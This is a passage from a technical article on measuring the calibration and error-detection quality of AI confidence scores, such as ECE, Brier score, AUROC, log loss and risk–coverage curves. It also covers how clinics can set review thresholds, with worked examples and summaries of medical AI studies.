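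Comparing skill scores can still be unfair when the spread of risks differs between groups. Hoessly simulated two groups of patients in which half had the event. Individual risks ranged evenly from 0 to 1 in the first group and clustered around 0.5 in the second. Predictions with random errors of up to 0.2 had a typical Brier score of 0.179 in the first group, while perfect predictions had 0.200 in the second. The baseline is 0.25 in both, so the flawed predictions would also have the higher skill score. Similarly, a model gets better scores on a set of exam questions that mixes trivial and impossible items than on a set of uniformly difficult ones.

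Comparing models or scores on the same answers avoids most of this and also reduces the effect of chance. The Brier score of 0.147 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.017, larger than its 0.013 advantage over the constant score. But chance affects both scores in much the same way, because the same answers are wrong for both. The margin for the difference between them is only about 0.006, so the advantage is probably real.

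### AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones

To calculate AUROC for errors, pair every correct answer with every wrong one. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence score, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For each confidence threshold, the curve plots the share of correct answers that pass against the share of wrong answers that pass. The area under it equals the fraction above.

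The example has 800 correct and 200 wrong answers, which make 160,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The 540 correct answers at 0.95 each outrank the 140 wrong answers with lower scores, which gives $540 \times 140 = 75{,}600$ pairs. Correct answers at 0.85 and 0.75 add 13,500 and 3,000, for a total of 92,100. Another 44,800 pairs are ties, and each counts as half. The AUROC is $(92{,}100 + 22{,}400)/160{,}000 = 0.716$.

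Ties make up 28% of the pairs here. They are common with stated confidence because models give only a few distinct values. The AUROC would be 0.576 if ties were counted as failures and 0.856 if they were counted as successes.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60 with 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 would leave the AUROC at 0.716 but make the scores much more overconfident. The table compares the example's original scores with the corrected scores and the constant score.

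| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model gave them | 0.075 | 0.147 | 0.716 |
| Corrected to 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.716 |
| Always 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 |

The constant score has a better ECE than the model's original scores and the same ECE as the corrected ones. The correction did not improve AUROC. The Brier score ranks the three in the order most users would choose, but the differences are small and don't show what changed.

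AUROC also doesn't measure how many errors there are. Someone who rechecks every answer below 0.90 in the example will recheck 400 answers and find 140 errors, about one in three. If the model were right 95% of the time and its scores ranked answers equally well, about one in ten of the rechecked answers would be wrong. Some researchers therefore call AUROC misleading when the event of interest is rare. Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUROC was never meant to measure the workload or the consequences of mistakes, and that the usual replacement, the area under the precision-recall curve, changes with how common the event is. For confidence scores, risk–coverage curves show the remaining errors more directly.

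The mix of cases also affects AUROC. In the first example with the 100 referral letters, the calibrated scores were 0.90 for the clearer letters and 0.65 for the harder ones. Within each group the AUROC is 0.5, because all the scores are equal, but for the 100 letters together it is 0.69. A doctor who receives only the harder letters could not use these scores to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

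### AUROC for detecting a disease

The AUROC in most medical papers measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, as in the earlier case of predicting death in hospital. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) use it in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* for models that look for 13 kinds of finding in X-rays. This AUROC can be high even when the model's confidence is useless for finding its mistakes.

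In a hypothetical set of 1,000 X-rays, half are from patients with fluid in the lungs. A model gives 450 of the 500 patients with fluid a risk of 0.90 and the other 50 a risk of 0.10. It gives 450 of the 500 patients without fluid a risk of 0.10 and the other 50 a risk of 0.90. Its AUROC for detecting fluid is 0.90, and its risks are perfectly calibrated. However, its confidence in its decision is 0.90 for every patient, since a 10% risk of fluid is a 90% chance of no fluid. The AUROC for detecting errors from that confidence is therefore 0.5, and the scores can't be used to distinguish the 100 mistakes from the 900 correct decisions.

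Readers can tell which AUROC a paper reports by whether it compares correct outputs with wrong ones or patients who have a condition with patients who don't.

Both kinds depend on which cases are in the test. Wang and colleagues estimated each patient's prior risk from notes written before the X-ray. For fluid in the lungs, the model's AUROC was 0.90 in the quarter of patients with the lowest prior risk and 0.81 in the quarter with the highest. An average over all patients would not have shown that the model did worse in the group where doctors were most likely to suspect the disease.

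### Log loss

The Brier score can rank a falsely certain model above a cautious one. In an example adapted from Hoessly, an answer has a 90% chance of being correct. A model that reports a confidence of 1.00 has an expected Brier score of 0.10, and a model that reports 0.75 has an expected score of 0.1125. Lower scores are better, so the model that rules out an error ranks higher.

Log loss, another strictly proper score, penalises certainty more heavily:

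$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

The log loss for a wrong answer is 3.0 at a confidence of 0.95, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. The Brier penalties for the same answers are all between 0.90 and 1.

Because of this difference, the two measures can disagree about which set of scores is better. The model's scores in the example have a log loss of 0.471, against 0.500 for the constant score of 0.80. If the model had stated 0.99 instead of 0.95, its Brier score would still be better than the constant's (0.151 against 0.160), but its log loss would be worse (0.545 against 0.500). Log loss is more useful if confident errors are the main concern.

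Log loss becomes infinite if even one wrong answer has a score of exactly 1. This matters for stated confidence because models often write 100%. Testers can cap the scores, but the result then depends on the cap. A wrong answer at the capped score has a loss of 4.6 if the cap is 0.99 and 9.2 if it is 0.9999. A paper that reports log loss for stated confidence should therefore give the cap.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score can be split as Murphy split the Brier score, so a tester can also measure how much of a model's log loss comes from poor calibration.

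### Calibration intercept and slope

Researchers who test clinical risk formulas often summarise calibration with two numbers from a logistic regression. For confidence scores, the regression predicts whether an answer is correct from the log odds of its score:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The calibration intercept is the value of $\alpha$ when the tester fixes $\beta$ at 1. It is 0 if the scores are right on average and negative if they are too high. The calibration slope is the value of $\beta$ when the regression estimates both $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A slope below 1 means the scores are too spread out, with the highest too high and the lowest too low.

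In the example, the intercept is −0.65 and the slope is 0.89. The intercept means the odds of a correct answer are about half what the score implies. A score of 0.95 implies odds of 19 to 1. Half of that is 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.90, which matches the observed accuracy. Since the slope is fairly close to 1, lowering the log odds of every score by the same amount would remove most of the overconfidence.

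Unlike ECE, these numbers require no bins, and they show the direction of the error and suggest how to correct it. But they describe a straight line on the log-odds scale, so they can fail to reveal that a model is overconfident in the middle of its range and underconfident at both ends. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 again cause problems, because their log odds are infinite.

Van Calster and colleagues give a worked case with ADNEX, a formula that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, the intercept was 0.81 and the slope 0.93, so the predicted risks were too low on average but had about the right spread. Correcting them with a regression of this kind reduced the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118 and the ECE from 0.091 to 0.017. AUROC stayed at 0.911. (The correction used the same women as the test, so the gains may be smaller in new patients.)

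The share of women that ADNEX classified correctly fell from 79% to 69%, because the corrected risks put more benign tumours above the 10% threshold that surgeons often use. Accuracy is not a proper measure at that threshold because it treats an unnecessary operation and a missed cancer as equally bad, while the threshold implies that the missed cancer is nine times worse.

### Which measures to report

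For clinical risk models, Van Calster and colleagues recommend AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of how much the model benefits decisions, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps this list. A test of confidence scores can use the same measures and plots, with correct and wrong outputs in place of the two groups of patients. The table covers the numerical summaries.

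| Measure | Question it answers | What it misses | When to report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | How far are scores from accuracy, on average? | Direction of the error; discrimination | With a reliability diagram and a description of the bins |
| Brier score | How close are scores to outcomes? | Whether calibration or discrimination is at fault | When comparing scores on the same answers |
| Brier skill score | How much better are the scores than a constant equal to the accuracy? | Differences in the mix of easy and hard cases | When accuracy differs between models or tests |
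| AUROC for errors | Do correct answers get higher scores than wrong ones? | Calibration; the number of errors | When people will use scores to choose answers for review |
| Log loss | How heavily do confident errors count against the scores? | The source of the fault; it is infinite after one error at a score of 1 | When near-certain errors matter most |
| Calibration intercept and slope | Are scores too high or low, or too spread out? | Curved patterns of miscalibration | For risk models, and before correcting scores |

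## Selective prediction curves and the choice of a threshold

In selective prediction, the model answers a case only if its confidence passes a threshold, and a person handles the rest. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those cases. A higher threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the confidence scores predict errors.

### Building a risk–coverage curve

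To draw the curve, a tester sorts the cases from highest to lowest confidence and works down the list, recording the error rate among the cases so far. The 1,000 answers from the earlier sections give these points:

| Lowest score the model answers | Coverage | Errors that get through | Risk | Errors among the cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 60 | 10% | 140 of 400 |
| 0.85 | 80% | 110 | 13.75% | 90 of 200 |
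| 0.75 | 90% | 150 | 16.7% | 50 of 100 |
| 0.60 | 100% | 200 | 20% | none sent |

Even at the strictest of these thresholds, 60 of the 200 errors still get through.

Four distinct scores allow only four thresholds. To reach 70% coverage, the model would have to answer half of the 200 cases at 0.85, and the risk could be from 8.6% to 15.7% depending on which half it answered. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the expected risk under a random order for tied cases, here 12.1%, so that the order of cases in the file doesn't affect the result.

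Raising the threshold does not always lower the error rate. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) gives an example from image recognition. One classifier reached a 2% error rate when answering 61.9% of the images, and another when answering 36.2%. A third never got below 5%, and its error rate rose again when it answered only its most confident cases. The fault lay in the confidence score. When Cattelan and Silva computed the score differently from the same raw outputs, without retraining, the third classifier reached 2% when answering 55.3% of the images.

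### The area under the curve

Researchers who compare many models often reduce each curve to one number, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). It is the average risk over all coverages:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

$R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident answers, and a lower AURC is better. The example has an AURC of 0.118. A constant score would give 0.200, the overall error rate, because it ranks answers no better than chance. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommends AURC because an ROC curve doesn't show coverage, which determines how much work is left for people. It also proves that if two models are equally accurate, one has the better risk–coverage curve throughout if and only if it has the better ROC curve throughout.

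When two models differ in accuracy, the one with the worse confidence scores can have the better AURC. For example, a second model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.90 has an AURC of 0.100, which is better than the first example's 0.118, even though its scores are useless for finding errors. Because it makes few errors, its risk is low at every coverage, whichever answers it keeps. The comparison is fair for choosing a whole system but misleading for judging the scores.

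Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, tried to make results comparable across problems by subtracting the smallest area possible at the same accuracy. A model reaches that area if it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. With an overall error rate of $r$, the smallest area is approximately

$$r + (1-r)\ln(1-r),$$

or 0.021 for the example. The remainder, 0.096, is the excess AURC.

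The subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. The second model has an excess AURC of 0.095, so its useless scores still get a slightly better result than the example's. Cattelan and Silva therefore also divide by the excess area of a random ranking, which gives 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. On this scale, the example gets 0.54 and the second model gets 1. Vazhentsev and colleagues use the reverse scale, with 1 for perfect and 0 for random, and focus on the part of the curve where the model abstains on at most half of the cases.

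These corrections matter most when the methods being compared differ widely in accuracy. On one set of published case reports, Sharma and colleagues compared a method that was right 96% of the time with others that were right about half the time. A confidence score that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones has an excess AURC of 0.04 at 96% accuracy and 0.35 at about 50%.

### How a few confident errors can decide the result

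An error near the top of the list raises the risk at almost every coverage, and raises it most at low coverage, where there are few answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) writes AURC as a weighted sum of errors, which makes the effect easy to calculate. Among 1,000 answers without ties, an error in first place adds 0.0075 to AURC and an error in the middle adds 0.0007, so the first counts nearly eleven times as much.

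Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive. They show a case in which AURC gave a better score to the image classifier that was less accurate and worse at ranking its answers. The better classifier made 446 errors, but a handful of very confident ones, on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled, were enough to reverse the comparison. Medical benchmarks can have the same problem, because mistakes in the answer key can make up most of the apparent errors at the highest confidence scores.

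Their alternative replaces risk with the share of all cases that are undetected errors. At 60% coverage in the example, this share is 6% (60 of 1,000), while the risk is 10% (60 of 600). The area under the new curve, AUGRC, depends only on the accuracy $a$ and the AUROC for errors:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Under the new measure, an error in the most confident prediction counts only twice as much as one in the middle of the ranking. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 kinds of confidence score on six image datasets, and switching to this measure changed the top three on five of the datasets.

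| Measure | Example (80% correct, informative scores) | Second model (90% correct, constant score) |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.118 | 0.100 |
| Excess AURC | 0.096 | 0.095 |
| Normalised AURC | 0.54 | 1 |
| AUGRC | 0.066 | 0.050 |
| AUROC for errors | 0.716 | 0.5 |

The second model also does better on AUGRC, because Traub and colleagues designed it to reward accuracy as well as ranking. Normalised AURC and the AUROC for errors are better suited to evaluating the confidence scores alone.

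A clinic will use one threshold, and none of these areas shows how a model performs at that threshold. If two curves cross, the model with the smaller area may be the worse choice at the coverage the clinic needs. Cattelan and Silva describe a more direct measure, the highest coverage at which a model achieves a required accuracy. In the example, a clinic can let the model answer 60% of cases if it requires 90% accuracy, but none if it requires 95%.

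A threshold that meets its target risk on one set of cases may miss it on another. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures this by tuning the threshold to each of several target risks and averaging the gap between the target and the risk on test cases. Some gap is inevitable because the number of errors varies by chance. If 10% of answers accepted at a threshold of 0.95 are wrong in the long run, the next 600 such answers will usually contain between 46 and 74 errors, a risk of 7.7% to 12.3%. A clinic that must keep its risk below 10% therefore needs a safety margin, which methods such as conformal prediction can calculate.

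### Setting a threshold from costs

Suppose that an undetected error costs as much as five reviews, and that reviewers always find the right answer. If the model's answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, accepting it has an expected cost of $5(1-p)$ reviews. This is less than the cost of one review when $p$ is above 0.80. In general,

$$\text{threshold} = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of an undetected error}}.$$

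This is a form of Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on whether a probability is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

In the example, answers with a score of 0.95 are correct 90% of the time. Both numbers are above 0.80, so this overconfidence doesn't change the decision to accept these answers. Answers with a score of 0.85 are correct only 75% of the time, so the clinic accepts answers that it should review.

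| Policy | Undetected errors | Reviews | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Accept scores above 0.80 | 110 | 200 | 750 |
| Accept groups that are really more than 80% correct | 60 | 400 | 700 |
| Review every answer | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The difference of 50 between the two middle rows comes entirely from the 200 answers at 0.85. Accepting them lets through 50 errors, which count as much as 250 reviews, while reviewing them all would take 200. Both policies rank the answers the same way, so the risk–coverage curve and the AUROC are also the same, and the loss comes from miscalibration alone.

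Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) derive a general formula for this loss in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. The loss for each case on the wrong side of the threshold is the difference between the true accuracy and the threshold, multiplied by a factor that depends on the costs. Here the factor is 5 and the difference is 0.05, which gives 0.25 per case, or 50 for 200 cases. The clinic can avoid the loss by correcting the score of 0.85 to 0.75 or by raising its threshold to 0.90. Either way, it needs checked cases to find out how accurate each score is. The advantage of correcting the scores is that it also works when accuracy doesn't rise steadily with confidence.

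Neither remedy helps if answers with the same score differ in how likely they are to be correct. The 200 answers at 0.85 might consist of 100 to routine questions, of which 95% are correct, and 100 to questions about rare diseases, of which 55% are. The average is still 75%, so a clinic that sees only the score should review all 200, at a cost of 200. If it could tell the two kinds apart, it would accept the routine answers and review the others, at a cost of 125. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variation within a score the grouping loss, and suggest estimating it before deciding whether a model needs more than recalibration.

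When errors are more serious, a clinic that trusts overconfident scores can do worse than it would without the model. If the clinic considers one undetected error as bad as 15 reviews, the threshold is 0.93. The 600 answers with a score of 0.95 pass, although only 90% of them are correct. Their 60 errors count as 900 reviews, and reviewing the other 400 answers brings the total to 1,300, compared with 1,000 for reviewing every answer.

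A single threshold also treats a wrong clinic phone number like a wrong dose. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, set a separate threshold for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points, and an unnecessary refusal loses $C$ points, so the model should answer when its chance of being correct is at least

$$\frac{L-C}{1+L}.$$

With $C = 2$, as in the main test, the threshold is 0.50 when the penalty for an error is 5 points and 0.94 when it is 50. The benchmark has 15,000 questions from medicine and other fields, half of which a model should refuse because they lack information or rest on a false premise. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but it refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 80% for GPT-5. The two models' overall utility was almost the same (0.730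 and 0.735 on a scale from 0 to 1). The penalties are less certain than these figures suggest, because language models estimated them by comparing questions in groups of four. The main test also used only each model's decision to answer or refuse, so it doesn't show whether finer confidence scores would have helped.

### The Med-PaLM experiment

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) ran an early medical test of selective prediction in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, the paper that introduced Google's medical language model, Med-PaLM. They tested Flan-PaLM, the general model from which they made Med-PaLM. For each MedQA question, they sampled 41 answers with written reasoning and counted how many agreed on the same option. If too few agreed, the model left the question unanswered.

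Accuracy rose as the model skipped more questions, reaching 82.5% when it skipped 45% of them. In the paper's main test, which used 11 samples per question, the model answered 67.6% of all questions correctly. Agreement between samples therefore helped predict errors, since skipping questions at random would have left accuracy unchanged. But it was far from a perfect predictor. If accuracy on all questions was about the same with 41 samples, the model would have been right on roughly half of the questions it skipped, and about 30% of its errors would have been on questions it still answered.

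Singhal and colleagues called the analysis preliminary, and later models soon surpassed its result. Med-PaLM 2 (*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, 2023) answered 86.5% of MedQA questions correctly without skipping any. The best models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested in 2026 got 94.7%.

### What happens to the cases the model passes on

A risk–coverage curve doesn't show what happens to the cases a model passes on. In Flan-PaLM's case, nobody answered the questions it skipped. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports that a checking step accepted 72.3% of a classifier's outputs and reduced accepted errors from about 1,425 to 564. The step sent the other errors, roughly 861, to a hypothetical review, so the study doesn't show how many a clinician would have corrected.

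The cases a model defers also tend to be hard. In the example, the model is right on 90% of the answers at 0.95 but 65% of the other 400. The gap was wider for a wildlife-image classifier in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. The study assumed a person would need five to ten seconds for a difficult image and one second for an easy one. Calculations that use the average review time can therefore underestimate the workload.

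People may find these cases hard too. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), experts scored only 34.2% on legal-contract questions that an AI had got wrong. The study estimated that even if the AI passed the experts all of its errors and nothing else, the combined score would rise only from 88.7% to 92.6%. Medical reviewers can also disagree. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (2025), a study of which drugs older emergency patients could stop taking, Socrates, Wright and colleagues had two senior medical students judge the same 75 medications. Their agreement on whether to stop a drug was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

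Reviewers' mistakes change the best threshold. If reviewers are right about 90% of the cases they receive, each review costs 1 for their time plus an average of 0.5 for their errors. Accepting the model's answer then costs less on average than reviewing it whenever the answer's chance of being correct is above 0.70. The 200 answers with a confidence of 0.85, which are 75% correct, should now be accepted without review, because accepting them costs 250 and reviewing them costs 300. To set a threshold, a clinic therefore needs to know how accurate its reviewers are on the cases referred to them.

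The curve also pools all errors, which can hide a problem with rare conditions. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 60 of 100 patients with a rare disease, but with low confidence, and misses the other 40 with high confidence. If it makes no prediction for uncertain cases, the only patients with the disease who still get a prediction are the 40 it misses. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models that predict 25 conditions from intensive-care records and chest X-rays. Leaving out uncertain cases often made the models worse at telling who had a condition among the remaining patients, even though their overall ECE was low.

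Finally, evaluations usually assume that clinicians treat a deferred case as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided how they would treat them. The AI, which was not a language model, predicted whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The table shows the clinicians' decisions on the conditions that the AI predicted incorrectly, plus a few that it predicted correctly, which the researchers included to make the deferral imperfect.

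| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI defers to them | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than without it. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, although they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it wasn't one. The increase in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and 2 points among those who had. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

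## How well confidence scores work for classifiers of clinical text

Sending uncertain cases to a person helps only if a classifier's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this with fine-tuned encoders on four kinds of task:

- predicting from MIMIC-III notes whether a patient would die
- assigning ICD-10 codes, the international codes for diagnoses, to hospital stays in MIMIC-IV
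- choosing one diagnosis for an outpatient visit
- detecting depression or anxiety in essays, social media posts and clinical descriptions

One study ranked test cases by several confidence scores, including softmax probabilities, Monte Carlo dropout, density scores and mixtures of these. It then scored each ranking on a normalised scale, where 1 is perfect, 0 is equivalent to rejecting cases at random and negative values are worse than random.

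Confidence scores helped on the outpatient task, where rejecting the least confident 40% of cases raised accuracy on the rest by 15%. If the 15% means percentage points, accuracy was 37.5 points higher on the kept cases than on the rejected ones. But doctors would still have to diagnose the rejected cases, two in every five, without the classifier's help.

For mortality, softmax probabilities scored 0.38, where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. Part of this score may come from the task. Most patients survive, so a classifier may predict survival for nearly everyone. In that case, its errors are mostly deaths, and its least confident predictions are for the patients with the highest predicted risk. Any model that ranks patients reasonably well by risk will therefore also give low confidence to many of its errors.

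The paper lists a score of −0.27 for entropy on the same task, which is probably a mistake. With only two outcomes, entropy falls steadily as the larger probability rises from 0.5 to 1. It therefore puts the patients in the same order as softmax and should also score 0.38. Anyone writing code for such a comparison can check that the two scores match when there are only two outcomes.

On code assignment, Monte Carlo dropout did worse than random rejection, even though it runs the network many times per note. This may be because classifiers often err by leaving off a rare code. If every run gives that code a probability near 0, the probability barely varies between runs and the omission looks certain. Codes assigned correctly may have probabilities nearer the middle, which vary more between runs and look doubtful.

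On some of the small mental health datasets, the scores were close to zero or negative. Small test sets make such results hard to interpret. With 100 texts and 20 errors, a confidence score unrelated to errors would usually have an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.64, so a modest benefit can appear or disappear by chance.

These figures come from the February 2025 preprint. Sharma and colleagues cite a version published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, whose figures may differ.

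### Four ordinary scores on published case reports

Fine-tuning an encoder requires labelled documents. A hospital that has none can instead ask a generative model to choose from a list of diagnoses. Sharma and colleagues compared confidence scores for this approach, using six open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of case descriptions. The first set has 300 invented descriptions of three mouth conditions, reviewed by an oral pathologist. The second has short symptom descriptions for six diagnoses. The third, which is the most realistic, has 669 published case reports covering seven diagnoses, with the disease names removed.

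They computed token probabilities for the option number, asked each model to state its confidence in its best guesses, and measured agreement across eight rewordings of the prompt and consistency across samples. The table gives averages over the six models on the case reports. The last two columns are calculated from these averages and assume that a person reviews the 20% of cases with the lowest confidence. The first of these columns gives the share of all errors that the reviewer would see, and the second gives the largest share possible for a classifier of that accuracy.

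| Confidence score | Accuracy | AUROC for errors (range over models) | Errors in the reviewed 20% | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 46.4% | 0.760 (0.686–0.805) | 28% | 37% |
| Stated confidence | 53.6% | 0.695 (0.554–0.805) | 31% | 43% |
| Agreement across prompts | 52.0% | 0.694 (0.564–0.756) | 29% | 42% |
| Sample consistency | 76.7% | 0.584 (0.495–0.644) | 28% | 86% |
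| Simulation method | 96.0% | 0.923 (0.912–0.959) | 88% | 100% |

Accuracy differs between rows because each method produces its own answers. Of the four ordinary methods, sample consistency gave the most accurate answers and the least useful scores. Reviewing the fifth of cases with the lowest scores would find 28% of its errors, not much more than the 20% expected from a random selection. The same review using token probabilities would also find 28% of the errors. However, the classifier was wrong more than half the time with that method, so a fifth of the cases couldn't contain all its errors, and 28% is much closer to the maximum possible.

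The poor result for sample consistency may be largely due to the low temperature setting. Sharma and colleagues used 0.2 in their main tests, which makes repeated answers very similar. When AlpaCare classified the symptom descriptions, 223 of 288 cases fell in the group with the highest consistency. Their average entropy was 0.00, so the samples almost always agreed, yet only 60% of these answers were correct. Higher temperatures might have produced more disagreement on the hard cases, but Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of temperature only on token probabilities, stated confidence and the simulation method.

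Some of the token probabilities came from models that had failed at the task. AlpaCare got 5.4% of the case reports right, while guessing at random among the seven diagnoses would get about 14%. Its ECE was 0.91, so its average confidence was about 0.96. Its macro-F1 was 1.5%. F1 combines the share of a diagnosis's cases that a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that diagnosis, and macro-F1 averages this over the diagnoses. A model could get the same accuracy and macro-F1 by giving every patient the same diagnosis. A tester who looked at the answers would discard such a classifier before checking its calibration.

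### How the simulation method works

The simulation method has the model write descriptions of imaginary patients with each diagnosis, then checks which ones resemble the real case. The model never has to classify the patient or rate an answer.

1. The user sets a prior probability for each diagnosis, equal for all of them if nothing is known beforehand.
2. The program draws a diagnosis at random according to these probabilities, and the language model writes a description of a patient who has it.
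3. An embedding model turns this description and the real one into lists of numbers, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The program measures the distance between the two lists.
4. If the distance is within a set tolerance, the program keeps the diagnosis. Otherwise it draws again, until it has kept 100.
5. The program starts another round from the diagnoses it kept, sometimes switching to a different one, and tightens the tolerance. After five rounds, the weighted share of each diagnosis among the last 100 is its probability.

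For a single tolerance, the result is

$$p(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,s(y)}{\sum_{k} \pi(k)\,s(k)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the prior probability of diagnosis $y$ and $s(y)$ is the share of descriptions written for $y$ that come close enough to the real case. Suppose that, for one of the breathless patients, 30% of the heart failure descriptions are close enough, 10% of the pneumonia descriptions and none of those for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. With equal priors, heart failure gets a probability of 0.75 and pneumonia 0.25. If the doctor considered pneumonia three times as likely as heart failure before reading the letter, each would get 0.50.

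A wrong prior does not always lead to a wrong diagnosis. On the mouth conditions, Sharma and colleagues gave the true diagnosis a prior of 0.14 and a wrong one 0.71. The method still raised the probability of the true diagnosis to 0.94 on average and classified 97% of the cases correctly. A variant that works with whole sets of probabilities instead of single diagnoses did not overcome the wrong prior, and its accuracy fell to 19%.

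The main versions of the simulation take 15 to 25 seconds per patient. Sharma and colleagues also trained a small network to reproduce the variant's results, and this network takes about 18 microseconds once the embedding is available. On the case reports, the network was right 97.5% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.883 for detecting errors.

### What accounts for the advantage

The simulation method replaces the classifier's answers as well as its confidence scores, so it has a different and much smaller set of errors to find. The gap between 0.923 and 0.760 therefore doesn't mean that simulation is better at finding a given model's errors. A hospital that keeps its existing classifier and swaps in only the simulation score can't expect the same AUROC.

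On excess AURC, the method's advantage over token probabilities is about thirtyfold (0.0037 against 0.1096). Sharma and colleagues argue that this measure removes the influence of accuracy, but it still favours more accurate classifiers. Dividing each score by the value for a random ranking at the same accuracy reduces the advantage to between three- and fivefold, which is still large but closer to the difference in AUROC.

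Much of the benefit seems to come from the embedding model. Sharma and colleagues built a simple classifier that picks the diagnosis whose average embedding is closest to that of the case. It was about as accurate as the simulation variant, but when they turned its similarities directly into probabilities, each of the seven diagnoses got a probability of about one seventh. This made the classifier extremely underconfident, with an ECE of 0.78.

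They then rescaled the similarities with a single number, fitted on about 134 case reports, a fifth of the total. On the rest, with Mistral-7B as the simulator, the simple classifier had an ECE of 0.0145, against 0.0166 for the simulation method, and a better Brier score, 0.054 against about 0.07. The fast network did better than both after the same rescaling, with a Brier score of 0.031 and an accuracy of 98.3%, compared with 96.4% for the simple classifier. For a hospital with a hundred or so labelled cases, the simple classifier is the sensible first choice. The simulation method makes more sense for a new or rare set of diagnoses with no labelled cases.

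The method's accuracy depends heavily on the embedding model. With the one used in the main tests, an OpenAI model, it classified 96.0% of the mouth conditions correctly when Mistral-7B wrote the descriptions. Accuracy fell to 81.3% with a small general model that runs on local hardware, and to 62.6% with BioClinicalBERT, so medical training evidently doesn't guarantee a useful measure of similarity. Using OpenAI's model means sending the patient's text to another company, so Sharma and colleagues advise against using that set-up with real patient records.

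### Errors that stay hidden

In all 12 errors that Sharma and colleagues examined on the mouth conditions, the simulation method classified oral cancer as a mucocele, a harmless cyst. It assigned the wrong diagnosis an average probability of 0.889, and in five cases the probability was almost 1. A clinic that sent only uncertain cases to a specialist could therefore miss these patients, even though the method's ECE on this set averaged only 0.023.

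The method is vulnerable to this because it treats agreement between the language model and the embedding model as evidence. If the language model's descriptions omit a feature that helps identify cancer, or the embedding model gives that feature little weight, a real cancer can look more like a typical mucocele. Running more simulations will then only confirm the mistake. Sharma and colleagues suggest using a second embedding model as an independent check, or sending patients for review based on particular features of the case, regardless of confidence.

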